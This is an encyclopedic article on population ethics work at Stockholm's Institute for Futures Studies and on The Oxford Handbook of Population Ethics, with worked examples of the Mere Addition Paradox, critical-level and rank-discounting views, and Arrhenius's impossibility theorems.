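# Population Ethics at the Institute for Futures Studies and The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics

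## The institute, its research projects and the problem they study

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Most moral principles assume a fixed set of people, so they give little help in judging a climate or family policy that changes who will be born and how many. The Institute for Futures Studies (Institutet för framtidsstudier, IFFS), an independent research foundation in Stockholm, has run two research projects on population ethics since 2015. Four philosophers who worked on the projects edited *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022).

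### From government office to research foundation

In 1971 the Swedish government asked a commission led by the cabinet minister Alva Myrdal what form futures studies should take in the country. The commission's final report was titled *Choosing One's Future*, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *History of the Institute*. On the commission's advice, the government opened a Secretariat for Futures Studies inside the Prime Minister's Office in 1973. *Framtidens fragmentering* (2023), a Lund University thesis on the secretariat's early history, recounts that the secretariat moved to a research council about ten years after it opened and lost its ties to political planning. It became an independent foundation in 1987.

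The Institute for Futures Studies is not fully independent of the government, which appoints its nine-member board and pays part of its costs through a subsidy. Research grants cover the rest. The board appoints the director, whose own interests matter so much because, according to the institute's *About us* page, the director writes a research program for the whole institute and leads it for four to six years.

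Gustaf Arrhenius, professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and already a specialist in obligations to future generations, became director of the Institute for Futures Studies on 1 November 2014. The Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study had announced the appointment that September (SCAS 2014). Directors usually leave after about six years, but the board extended his term in June 2018 until 2026, according to the institute's *Gustaf Arrhenius receives prolonged appointment as director of the institute* (2018). His staff page, *Gustaf Arrhenius*, lists him as director, and none of the ten latest items on the institute's *News* page, which run to 19 November 2026, concerns a successor. The institute also reported that the government had appointed Tobias Krantz, a former minister for higher education and research, as the board's new chair from 23 April 2026.

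### The Mere Addition Paradox

A small example shows the problem that the institute's philosophers have worked on. Welfare here means how well a person's whole life goes for that person. A welfare number above zero means the life is worth living, and 1 or 2 means it is barely worth living.

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 90 | 90 million | 90 |
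| B | the same 1 million at 91, plus 99 million others at 1 | 190 million | 1.9 |
| C | the same 100 million people as in B, all at 2 | 200 million | 2 |

Everyone in A is a little better off in B, which also contains 99 million other people whose lives are just barely worth living. It is hard to identify anyone the change would harm. Dominance Addition is the condition that raising the welfare of everyone in a population and also adding people with positive welfare makes the outcome better. Under this condition, B is better than A.

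C has the same number of people as B, but it has no inequality and its total and average welfare are higher. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism is the condition that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower total welfare. By this condition, C is better than B. The condition only rules out counting equality against a population with higher total and average welfare, so one can accept it without valuing equality.

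If C is better than B and B is better than A, then, by transitivity, C is better than A. A population of a hundred million people with lives barely worth living would then be better than one of a million people with wonderful lives.

Most people recoil at this, and the Quality condition expresses their reaction. Under Quality, there is at least one population of people with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone has very low positive welfare. If A is such a population, then A is at least as good as C, which contradicts the conclusion that C is better than A.

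The argument also works for a population better off than A. If any number of people, *n*, at any welfare level, *h*, each gain one point and *m* people are added at some tiny positive level, *e*, the average becomes *e* + *n*(*h* + 1 − *e*)/(*n* + *m*), which falls towards *e* as *m* grows. With enough extra people, a population with everyone equally well off, slightly above that average, still consists of lives barely worth living. If welfare 2 in the example seems too high for a life barely worth living, adding 999 million people to the original million lowers the average to 1.09, and a billion people at 1.1 can replace C.

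Dominance Addition, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and transitivity therefore imply what the British philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with very high welfare, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit's own argument, the Mere Addition Paradox, was slightly weaker. In his version the original people stay at the same level, the premise is only that adding the extra people does not make things worse, and the conclusion is that C is not worse than A. Giving the original million an extra point of welfare, as the argument above does, makes the step to B harder to reject.

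An impossibility theorem proves that no theory can satisfy every condition on a list of plausible ones, and this is among the simplest in the field. We have to reject at least one condition, and each choice has a drawback. A utilitarian who adds up total welfare rejects Quality and accepts C. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare rejects Dominance Addition, since the average falls from 90 to 1.9 in B, but must then also say that adding people in slightly milder agony improves a population in agony. An egalitarian can object to the 90-point gap in B. The American philosopher Larry Temkin has argued for rejecting transitivity. This preserves the judgment about A and C, but someone who prefers C to B, B to A and A to C then has no best option among the three.

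The non-identity problem is another difficulty, which arises when a choice affects which people will exist. Suppose a government burns cheap fuel now, and life two centuries later is worse than it would have been, though still worth living. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive their children, so perhaps nobody alive by then would have existed under a cleaner policy. None of them can complain that the government made them worse off, because the alternative for each of them was never to exist. The policy still seems wrong, but it is hard to explain why with a theory that considers only harm to particular people.

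### Valuing Future Lives, 2015–2018

Krister Bykvist, a professor of practical philosophy, led the earlier of the two projects, which the Swedish Research Council funded. The other members were Arrhenius, Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera. The practical motive was that governments already make decisions about health care, climate and parental leave that affect how many people will live, mostly without asking what that effect is worth. In the project description, the Institute for Futures Studies' *Valuing future lives*, the group called the literature on the paradoxes huge but largely inconclusive and proposed to question six assumptions that philosophers often take for granted.

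The group wanted to question the assumption that existence is neither a benefit nor a harm to the person who exists. If that assumption is right, the 99 million extra people in B gain nothing by existing, and Dominance Addition has to rest on something other than their interests. Another assumption is that terms such as "very high" welfare, "very low" welfare and "very small" differences between levels make sense. The Quality condition cannot be stated without such terms. The group also wanted to question whether population ethics is mainly about the welfare of a population's members, a view that leaves little room for equality to count in its own right.

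The assumption about method probably matters most. Philosophers usually reject any theory that violates one of the conditions, for example by implying the Repugnant Conclusion. But an impossibility theorem shows that no theory can satisfy all the conditions, so this rule would eliminate every theory.

The last two assumptions concern how population ethics is applied. One is that we must settle on a single theory, and be certain of it, before addressing any practical problem. The other is that the value of population changes is irrelevant to democratic decisions, because democracy counts only the preferences of people who exist now. The group thought that rejecting or revising some of the six assumptions was the key to an adequate theory. Several of them, including the pass-or-fail rule, the demand for certainty and the claim about democracy, reappeared as research questions in the much larger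 project that followed.

### The climate program, 2018–2023

Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation that funds research in the humanities and social sciences, granted SEK 40.93 million for the climate program, *Climate Ethics and Future Generations*. Arrhenius led it, with Bykvist and the political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström as co-leaders, and a steering committee that included the junior researchers met every month. In the final report to the funder, Arrhenius counted 33 core researchers, about half of them at the institute, as well as 32 workshops and four scientific conferences. The report appears on the grant page, *Climate ethics and future generations* (Arrhenius 2017), which dates from the award.

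The work had three themes. Under population ethics, the researchers looked for ways out of the paradoxes and asked what ordinary people think about them. They also asked whether it helps to bring in values other than welfare, or to restate the principles in terms of what we ought to do instead of what is better. Under climate justice, they started with the non-identity problem and asked whether emissions wrong future people even if they harm none of them. They then asked how countries and generations should share the costs of climate policy, and how a democracy might represent people who do not exist yet. The third theme, "From Theory to Practice", covered how to decide when unsure which moral theory is right, the links between climate and demography, and public attitudes.

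Almost all the available information about the program's performance comes from its own reports to its funder. Arrhenius's final report credits the program with nineteen spin-off projects that have received external funding. The Institute for Futures Studies' *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* also gave a total of nineteen, but only nine of those had funding at the time. The other ten may all have received funding later, though that would be an unusually high success rate for grant applications.

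According to the reports, the program held together a group scattered from Oxford to Canberra largely through small part-time posts. In 2018 Hilary Greaves and Ralf Bader of Oxford, Katie Steele of the Australian National University and Johan Gustafsson of York each had a contract for 20 percent of full time. Campbell and Mosquera worked on the program full time in Stockholm, and it paid three quarters of their salaries. Clare Heyward and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns kept 20 percent posts when they left for permanent jobs in Norway and Canada. Edward Page of Warwick stayed from September 2018 to April 2019, and Bader worked full time in Stockholm from September to December 2019.

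The Institute for Futures Studies' *Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, written in the program's second year, reports that travel in 2018 cost SEK 773,567 against a budget of SEK 298,597, mostly for bringing members and associates to Stockholm. The original plan was for twelve workshops over the life of the program, but the organizers had already arranged eight by the middle of 2019. They defended this by arguing that philosophers, economists and demographers need to meet in person before they can understand each other's methods. At the opening conference in September 2018, Bykvist ran a "speed-dating" session in which researchers explained their work and the organizers paired up those with common interests. In 2021 the institute conceded that getting people to write papers together across disciplines was still difficult, and said it wanted a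 better gender balance at its events.

The pandemic stopped the research visits in 2020, but the workshops continued. By June 2021 the program had held nine workshops online or in hybrid form, helped by new sound and video equipment at the institute. The organizers used a platform where participants could leave the main presentation and talk informally in small groups at virtual tables.

### Meetings and visitors

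A workshop on population ethics on 23 May 2018 brought the philosophers together with demographers and economists, including Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge, to discuss the size of present and future generations. Dasgupta also gave a public seminar that day on the earth's carrying capacity and the optimum global population. A second meeting, on 25–26 June, covered justice and future population size.

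On 7–8 December 2018 the subject was population ethics and uncertainty. The example above assumes that we know exactly which population each choice will produce. Real policies only make different populations more or less likely, and one might hope that the paradoxes become less serious once this risk is considered. Speakers included Greaves, Gustafsson, Jacob Ross and Christian Tarsney.

A year later, on 6–7 December 2019, Anders Herlitz and Henrik Andersson organized a workshop on incommensurability, the idea that two options may not be equally good even though neither is better. This bears directly on A and C, because if a few excellent lives and a great many poor ones cannot always be ranked against each other, some of the steps that lead to the Repugnant Conclusion may not be available. The speakers included Ruth Chang, John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who have all written extensively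 on such comparisons.

Campbell organized the workshop on non-identity held on 10–11 February 2020, one of the program's last before the pandemic. He spoke on indeterminacy and non-identity, and Bykvist spoke on what is at stake between actual and merely possible beings.

Many of the visits clustered around these meetings:

| Visitor | Home university | Dates in Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Iwao Hirose | McGill | 15 May–30 June 2018 |
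| Simon Beard | Cambridge | 21–25 May 2018 and 30 September–4 October 2019 |
| Larry Temkin | Rutgers | 25–27 June 2018 |
| Ralf Bader | Oxford | 1 September–31 December 2019 |
| John Broome | Oxford | 5–9 December 2019 |
| Jeff McMahan | Oxford | 9–20 February 2020 |

Temkin attended the June workshop and then gave a seminar that questioned common assumptions about the goodness of outcomes. McMahan took part in the non-identity workshop and afterwards spoke on creating happy animals in order to eat them. This raises a similar puzzle, because the animals would not otherwise have existed.

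Greaves directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute while she held her part-time post in the program. Several members of the program visited her institute, Gustafsson for a long stay, and its researchers Tarsney and Teru Thomas came to the Stockholm workshops. The program had a looser connection with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity. Beard worked there, and Campbell gave a talk there in June 2019 titled "The Fanatical Repugnant Conclusion".

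The final conference took place on 6–8 September 2023 on Långholmen, an island in Stockholm. The organizers said that more than 40 researchers had taken part in the program (Institute for Futures Studies, *Final Conference, 6–8 September 2023 Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, 2023). The abstracts suggest that the researchers still disagreed. Broome argued that the "continuum argument", one of Parfit's best-known routes to the Repugnant Conclusion, is invalid, and that the many philosophers who had tried to escape it were answering a challenge that did not exist. Gustafsson argued against the view that only the interests of actual people count, presenting a case in which a utilitarian who holds that view must choose what is worse for every person whose interests matter.

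Melinda Roberts of the College of New Jersey discussed two intuitions that go back to the philosopher Jan Narveson: we favor making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people. Many population ethicists think the first rules out the second. Roberts believed that the two can be reconciled, but acknowledged that her paper would suggest this more than prove it. Malcolm Fairbrother, a sociologist, reported an experiment in which laypeople faced a version of the Mere Addition Paradox.

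### Since 2023

The institute has kept future generations in the title of its current overall research program, "Humanity's path forward – democracy, technology, society, and future generations", which Arrhenius heads. He also coordinates the project "Sustainable population in the time of climate change". The Institute for Futures Studies' *We are working towards a better future*, a page for prospective donors and partners, presents that project alongside the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Both titles suggest that the climate program's interests continue, though titles are weak evidence of how much of the work is population ethics in the strict sense.

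Recent news from the Institute for Futures Studies suggests a focus on applied research. None of the ten items it published between late May and mid-November 2026 is about population ethics. The closest are a May piece arguing that climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes, and an October study in which around eight in ten people in Sweden agreed that wealthy countries should help poorer ones tackle climate change. Ten items are a small sample, though, and philosophy papers seldom make the news.

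## The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics

Many of the same philosophers and a wider group of colleagues address these problems in *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, Bykvist and colleagues, 2022), which has an introduction and 26 chapters over 648 pages. Six chapters are on ways out of the paradoxes, ten on the philosophical and methodological assumptions behind them, and ten on applications that range from climate change to disability and gamete donation.

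### Who wrote it

Work on the Handbook began before the climate program did, and Oxford University Press bore the costs of publishing it. In 2021, the Institute for Futures Studies nonetheless counted it among the books the program had generated and described it as "to a large extent written by program members". The editors then expected it in December 2021, but it came out in 2022.

The description is accurate only if links to the program are counted generously. Of the 29 people who wrote chapters, eight held posts in the program (Arrhenius, Bader, Bykvist, Greaves, Gustafsson, Kolk, Mosquera and Spears), and they wrote or co-wrote eight chapters, fewer than a third. The institute's self-evaluation also credits John Broome, Mark Budolfson, Wlodek Rabinowicz, Melinda Roberts and Stéphane Zuber with research or contacts that helped the program. Including them brings the total to 13 chapters,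 half the book. Six more authors, including Temkin, McMahan and Chang, came to Stockholm as visitors or speakers. About two thirds of the authors therefore had some link with the program, but many were already leading figures in a small field and would probably have been invited anyway.

The editors discussed the book in *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, an interview published by their own institute, the Institute for Futures Studies. Arrhenius said that the book takes readers to the frontiers of research, and Finneron-Burns knew of no other volume that brings these views together. These are the editors' own opinions and don't substitute for a review. Both advised newcomers to start instead with part four of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

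### Critical levels

One way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding everything up. An extra life then improves the outcome only if its welfare is above that level. The economist Walter Bossert wrote the Handbook's chapter on these views.

If the critical level is 5, population A from the Mere Addition Paradox, with a million people at 90, is worth 1 million × (90 − 5), or 85 million. Population C, with a hundred million people at 2, is worth 100 million × (2 − 5), or −300 million, so A is now far better than C. The argument fails at its first step, from A to B, because B is worth −310 million. Adding 99 million people whose lives are worth living makes the outcome much worse, even though everyone who was already there gains.

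A problem arises when we must choose between two additions. Adding one person in misery, at −10, changes the total by −15. Adding ten people at 3, whose lives are all worth living, changes it by −20. It is therefore better to add the miserable person. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, which Arrhenius introduced in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (2000).

In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, the preprint of the Handbook's fourth chapter, the economists Asheim and Zuber (2018) described a dilemma about where to set the critical level. If it is zero or below, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. If it is above zero, then for any population of terrible lives, there is a population in which every life is worth living that counts as worse, which they call the very sadistic conclusion. With a critical level of 5, a million people at welfare level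 −90 are worth −95 million, while 48 million people at level 3 are worth −96 million.

*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues that the Sadistic Conclusion may be a less serious threat to critical-level views than it appears. A defender can point out that both additions make the outcome worse, and the ten mediocre lives make it slightly worse than the miserable life does, so nobody is calling the miserable life good. But this only restates the view, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks that adding a life worth living does not make the world worse.

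### Discounting by rank

Asheim and Zuber's own solution, first set out in Asheim and Zuber (2014), *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, is to give people different weights according to how well off they are. Line everyone up from worst off to best off. The worst-off person's welfare counts in full, the next person's is multiplied by a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the next person's by β², and so on. In the simplest version, with a critical level of zero, the value of a population is

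*w*₁ + β*w*₂ + β²*w*₃ + …

where *w*₁ is the welfare of the worst off. If *n* people all have the same welfare *z*, the sum is *z*(1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β). However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds *z*/(1 − β). With β at 0.99, any number of people at welfare 2 are worth at most 200. A million people at 90 are worth about 9,000, so no population at 2 can ever catch up.

The table compares three theories on the same cases. The last two rows give the change in value when the new people join population A.

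| Case | Total welfare | Critical level of 5 | Rank-discounting, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million at 90 | 90 million | 85 million | 9,000 |
| B: 1 million at 91, 99 million at 1 | 190 million | −310 million | 100 |
| C: 100 million at 2 | 200 million | −300 million | 200 |
| Add one person at −10 to A | −10 | −15 | −100 |
| Add ten people at 3 to A | +30 | −20 | −832 |

Asheim and Zuber proved that a theory that adds up welfare weighted by rank avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the very sadistic conclusion and the "reversed repugnant conclusion" (that a single, slightly happier person is better than any number of very happy people) if and only if it meets two conditions. The second-worst-off person must get some weight, and the weights of infinitely many people must add up to a finite number. Total utilitarianism fails the second condition because it gives everyone a weight of 1.

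Rank-discounting avoids the very sadistic conclusion, but the last row of the table shows that it still makes adding ten lives worth living to A much worse than adding one miserable life. Each person added at the bottom moves a million happy people one place up the ranking, where they count for less. Asheim and Zuber do prove that some versions of their theory satisfy a weaker condition: there is some number of sufficiently terrible lives that is never better to add than lives worth living. The life in the example, at −10, isn't terrible enough for this condition to apply.

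The discount factor β is also awkward to choose. If β is 0.99, three people at 90 are better than any number of people at 2, which even most opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion would find extreme. If β is 0.999999, it takes about 22,500 people at 90 to be better than any number at 2.

Asheim and Zuber acknowledge other costs:

- Doubling a population can reverse a ranking. With β at 0.5, two people at 0 and 10 are better than two people at 3 (5 against 4.5). Duplicate everyone, and the people at 3 are better off as a group (5.6 against 3.75).
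- A trivial gain for one person can outweigh huge losses for others. Suppose one person is at 1, two thousand are at 5 and any number are at 90. With β at 0.99, raising the worst-off person to 2 justifies lowering everyone at 90 to 10.
- We cannot evaluate a policy by looking only at the people it affects. Adding someone at 50 makes things worse if a million others have lived at 90, and slightly better if they lived at 10. We would need to know how well the dead lived and what our descendants will do.

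Asheim and Zuber openly accept the last drawback, but it is a large one for a theory meant to help with climate policy. Critical-level views avoid it because they add up each person's contribution separately, so unaffected people cancel out of any comparison.

### Can adding a person be neutral?

Many people think creating a person with a decent life makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality, and he spent much of his book *Weighing Lives* (2004) trying to make sense of it before giving it up.

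Neutrality cannot mean that the world is equally good with or without the extra person. Suppose adding someone at welfare level 3 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person at level 8. Then the two enlarged worlds are equally good, although the second is better for the added person and worse for nobody. A defender of neutrality has to say instead that the enlarged world is incommensurable with the original. This can be expressed with a "critical range", say from 0 to 10, where one outcome is better than another only if it ranks higher at every critical level in the range.

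Broome's main objection is that this kind of neutrality is greedy: adding people can cancel out real harms to others, which is strange if adding people is really neutral. Suppose a policy reduces existing people's total welfare by 500 points and also adds 100 people, each with a welfare of 7. The net change is +200 at a critical level of 0 and −800 at a critical level of 10. The two outcomes are therefore incommensurable, so we can't say that the policy made things worse, though it plainly would have without the extra people.

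Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replied that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality, and that incommensurability has a good explanation, since different people may permissibly prefer different outcomes. He also sketched another interpretation of neutrality, which he developed in the Handbook. On the usual interpretation, a life can be good for the person living it without making the world better. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Getting Personal*, removed this gap between personal and overall good by making the neutral range personal, so that a life within the range is neither better nor worse for the person living it than never existing. Some of these lives can still be better than others, as long as each is incommensurable with non-existence.

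Rabinowicz admitted that this has worrying implications for utilitarians who accept a neutral range. One is that the Repugnant Conclusion returns. If the range runs from 0 to 10 and everything inside it is personally neutral, the lives that are barely worth living are the ones just above 10. Even at a critical level of 10, a billion people at 10.1 are worth 100 million, while a million people at 90 are worth only 80 million. The conclusion may be easier to accept in this form, because lives at 10.1 are a good deal better than lives at 0.1. The new interpretation also leaves the greediness calculation unchanged.

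Broome (2022) continued the exchange in the next chapter, *Loosening the Betterness Ordering of Lives*. Thornley, among others, has pressed the greediness objection further, arguing in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* that on critical-range views even lives with nothing good or bad in them can swallow up value elsewhere.

Ruth Chang also relies on a relation beyond better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. She uses it against the continuum argument, in which we start with a population of excellent lives, lower the quality slightly, increase the numbers enormously and judge the result better. After enough repetitions, the lives are barely worth living. Chang's Handbook chapter is "How Not to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion". She makes her positive case in its companion, *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, arguing that only parity preserves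 the idea behind each step, that a large gain in quantity can compensate for a small loss of quality.

The natural reading is that a loss can be compensated without the result being better. If two neighboring populations in the sequence are merely on a par, we cannot conclude from the chain of comparisons that the last population is better than the first. The drawback is that at some point in the sequence, lowering everyone's welfare very slightly and multiplying the population by a thousand does not make things better. Many people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion will be happy to accept this, but it means denying a judgment that looked compelling when we considered the step by itself.

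### Must a theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?

Every way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion has had drawbacks so far, and some contributors think trying to avoid it is misguided. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that no plausible theory avoids it, including theories famous for doing so. They say philosophers have missed this by considering only cases in which no one exists outside the two populations being compared.

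Average utilitarianism is an example. Suppose a billion people have already lived at a welfare level of −10, which nobody can change. Adding a million people at 90 raises the average to about −9.9, while adding 100 million people at 2 raises it to about −8.9. An average utilitarian must therefore choose the 100 million drab lives over the million wonderful ones, which is what the theory was supposed to prevent.

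A critic could reply that this is a different and milder problem. The original case repels people because the world contains only drab lives when it could have been full of wonderful ones. In the new case, most of the world is miserable either way. Still, the example weakens the Repugnant Conclusion as a test. If total and average utilitarianism both require choosing many drab lives over fewer excellent ones in some situations, we cannot dismiss total utilitarianism just because it requires this choice.

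Another strategy is to question the intuition itself. Huemer (2008), *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepted the Repugnant Conclusion and argued that several distorting factors may influence people's opposition to it. One possible factor is the difficulty of imagining large numbers. We can picture a happy person and a bored one, but a hundred million bored people and a hundred billion feel much the same. Gustafsson (2022), *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, is the Handbook's chapter in this debate. Such arguments can only show that the intuition is weak evidence, since an unreliable judgment may still be correct. They also cast doubt on other intuitions about huge populations, including some that philosophers use against rival theories.

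These doubts led to an unusual joint statement. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, published in the journal *Utilitas*, agreed on three claims:

1. A theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
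3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may be decisive.

The first claim rejects the pass-or-fail method that *Valuing Future Lives* had questioned, but only for this one condition. The signatories neither accept nor reject the Repugnant Conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favor. Asheim and Zuber could therefore sign even though they had designed a theory partly to avoid it.

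Of the 29 signatories, Campbell, Gustafsson, Spears and Orri Stefánsson gave the institute as an affiliation. Greaves and Steele, also members of the climate program, signed under their universities. Seven signatories wrote Handbook chapters. Campbell was the only one of the Handbook's four editors to sign, though the other three may have had reasons other than disagreement for not signing.

The signatories agree for different reasons, and they say that they reject some of one another's. Some distrust the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion, some think the impossibility theorems are good arguments for it, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the question to make sense. The statement is good evidence that many specialists no longer reject a theory simply because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but it provides little evidence about which theory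 is right.

### Population size and family size

The editors wanted the Handbook to offer practical guidance to policy-makers, according to its library description (Arrhenius et al.). Greaves's chapter addresses the most obvious practical question, which is what population size would be best. The answer depends partly on how welfare changes with the number of people and partly on the theory we use to value the result.

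Suppose average welfare is 100 − (*N* − 5)² when *N* billion people are alive, so that it peaks at 100 with five billion. Under average utilitarianism the optimum is five billion. Under total utilitarianism it is about 9.3 billion, where average welfare has fallen to 81 but total welfare is about 50% higher than at five billion. A critical level of 5 reduces this optimum only slightly, to 9.2 billion. In this example, the choice between average and total utilitarianism matters far more than the dispute over critical levels. The real curve is unknown and changes with technology. The number of people alive at once also differs from the number who will ever live, because a larger population today might help its descendants or use up what they need.

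Budolfson and Spears are skeptical that such questions matter much for policy. Their main example is climate change. They compare the United Nations' central projection with a scenario in which birth and death rates everywhere moved to replacement levels at once, which no policy could achieve. In that scenario, the population in 2050 would be about nine billion instead of ten, and emissions would be about 10 percent lower, at a time when they need to be near zero. The difference is small because of population momentum. High-fertility countries have more young girls than adult women, so births keep rising for decades even if each woman has fewer children. Budolfson and Spears add that every plausible theory of population implies that we should cut emissions about as fast as politics allows.

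This is convincing for emissions over the next few decades. But they draw a much broader conclusion, that uncertainty about population ethics is not an important problem for policy-making. That would also have to be true of parental leave, fertility treatment and efforts to prevent human extinction, none of which has the same deadline.

According to the Institute for Futures Studies, Sarah Conly's chapter argues that states can be justified in taking certain measures that prevent people from having many children. She reasons that no single child causes the damage of overpopulation, but people share a responsibility to prevent it. The argument resembles a common one about pollution, that regulation is legitimate even though each driver's contribution is negligible. In the interview about the Handbook, Arrhenius separated the question of what states may do to limit family size from the question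 of whether a larger population would be better. He recalled that people associated his doctoral thesis with the population control of repressive regimes.

The evidence that Budolfson and Spears collected supports the objection that restricting something as personal as having children achieves too little to be justified. Across developing countries, the number of children women have closely follows the number they say they want, so better access to contraception may not lower birth rates much. Coercive programs have caused serious harm, and it is not clear how well they worked. China's fertility rate fell from about six children per woman in 1970 to below four in 1980, before the one-child policy began, and demographers still dispute how much further the policy lowered it.

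This does not defeat Conly's position. Momentum makes population policy slow to take effect, but small differences in birth rates compound, and the damage she is concerned about need not be limited to carbon emissions before 2050. Her claim about shared responsibility could also be true even where coercion would be wrong. People would then have a moral reason to have smaller families, and the state would have little more to do than provide education and contraception.

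## Attempts to escape the impossibility theorems

Temkin has proposed giving up transitivity, which seems to be the easiest way out of the Mere Addition Paradox because we could then keep all three of its conditions. Philosophers connected with the institute have examined this approach and several others. Arrhenius told the climate program's funder that most of the results were negative.

### From "better" to "ought"

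Without transitivity, the ranking of A, B and C is circular, so each is worse than one of the others. Act-consequentialists hold that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, and wrong otherwise, so on their view every choice among the three is wrong.

One could accept this as a genuine moral dilemma and advise people to avoid such situations. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, chapter 8 of the Handbook, rejects such dilemmas because they violate Separate Satisfiability, a principle he adapts from Jan Österberg. In any situation, it requires at least one act that would not be wrong if the agent performed it. Without this principle, morality could make demands that are logically impossible to meet.

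A consequentialist could say instead that when no act is right, none is wrong either. Arrhenius replies by adding an option in which everyone has a terrible life. Choosing it would obviously be wrong, but the revised theory implies that it is neither right nor wrong, because A, B and C still form a circle.

A bolder move is to stop ranking outcomes and ask which acts are wrong. David Boonin has argued that the paradox can be solved in this form, since nothing like transitivity holds for permissibility. One of Parfit's examples supports him. If a woman's only options are to have a child with a mild disability or to have no child, she may do either. She may also have no child when the alternative is to have the same child without the disability. But if all three options are open, it seems wrong to choose the disability. An option can become wrong because of what else is available, so we can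 consistently say that C is the right choice over B, that B is permissible when the alternative is A, and that we ought to choose A from all three.

Arrhenius responds with conditions that take the other options into account. Most have the form "if it is wrong in this situation to choose X, it is also wrong to choose Y". He also adds a population, D, which in the earlier example could be 100 million people at 2.5. The paradox then returns in four steps:

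1. C and D are the same size and perfectly equal, and everyone is better off in D. Choosing C is therefore wrong.
2. C is more equal than B and has more total welfare. If choosing C is wrong, so is choosing B.
3. Everyone in A is better off in B, and the extra people in B have lives worth living. If choosing B is wrong, so is choosing A.
4. Everyone in A has an excellent life, and everyone in D has a life barely worth living. If choosing A is wrong, so is choosing D.

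Every available act is now wrong, which contradicts Separate Satisfiability. The argument assumes neither transitivity nor any ranking of outcomes.

Parfit's example shows why the third step is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the parents would be better off with a child. Having the child with the disability is wrong when they could have the same child without it, but this doesn't make it wrong to have no child. Similarly, B may be wrong because C is fairer to the same hundred million people, but that is no objection to A, where most of those people never exist.

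Arrhenius concedes in a note that the third step may be too insensitive to context, so he replaces it with two conditions that he thinks are much harder to deny. One is that there is some number of horrible lives that it would be wrong to add if we could add people with lives worth living instead. The other is that there is some very large benefit that it would be wrong to withhold from a vast number of people to give one person a tiny benefit. He reports that these still conflict with Separate Satisfiability, a version of Quality and two conditions about equality. This result is stronger, but its proof is much more complicated, and he leaves it to his other work.

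He also proves a version about goodness that replaces transitivity with Maximality, the condition that in any set of populations at least one is not worse than any other. This version is less persuasive because the circular ranking of A, B and C violates Maximality, so anyone who accepts that ranking has already rejected Maximality.

### Gaps between good lives and great ones

Arrhenius regards what he calls his sixth impossibility theorem as his strongest. It has five conditions, which roughly say:

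- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** lifting enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one person.
- **Non-Elitism:** a slight loss to one person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
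- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of bad lives that is never better to add than lives worth living.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** whatever population we start from, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, a draft of the Handbook's ninth chapter, Carlson (2015) accepted all five conditions but questioned the background assumption that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. The proof needs this assumption because it lowers someone's welfare slightly each time it applies the conditions, until an excellent life has become a terrible one.

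Many philosophers' views conflict with this. Parfit thought a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an endless life of nothing but muzak and potatoes, even though each drab day would add the same value. If he was right, no number of small improvements turns the drab life into the ecstatic one.

Carlson modeled this idea by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods and one for lower goods. We compare lives by their scores for higher goods and use the scores for lower goods only to break ties. A slight difference in welfare is always a difference in lower goods. To compare populations, we add up each score across everyone and apply the same rule. Carlson showed that this theory satisfies all five conditions.

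It also blocks the simple paradox. If the million people at 90 have higher goods and nobody at 2 has any, then C has less total welfare than B, so the step from B to C fails and A stays better than C.

Carlson's theory violates Inequality Aversion, a condition in two of Arrhenius's other theorems. Carlson replied that this condition is not especially plausible, since it implies that giving enough people one extra second of mild pleasure is at least as good as lifting a great many people to the highest level imaginable. His own theory has the opposite problem, that adding a single excellent life would make up for any number of lives slightly worse than nothing, because those lives contain only lower goods.

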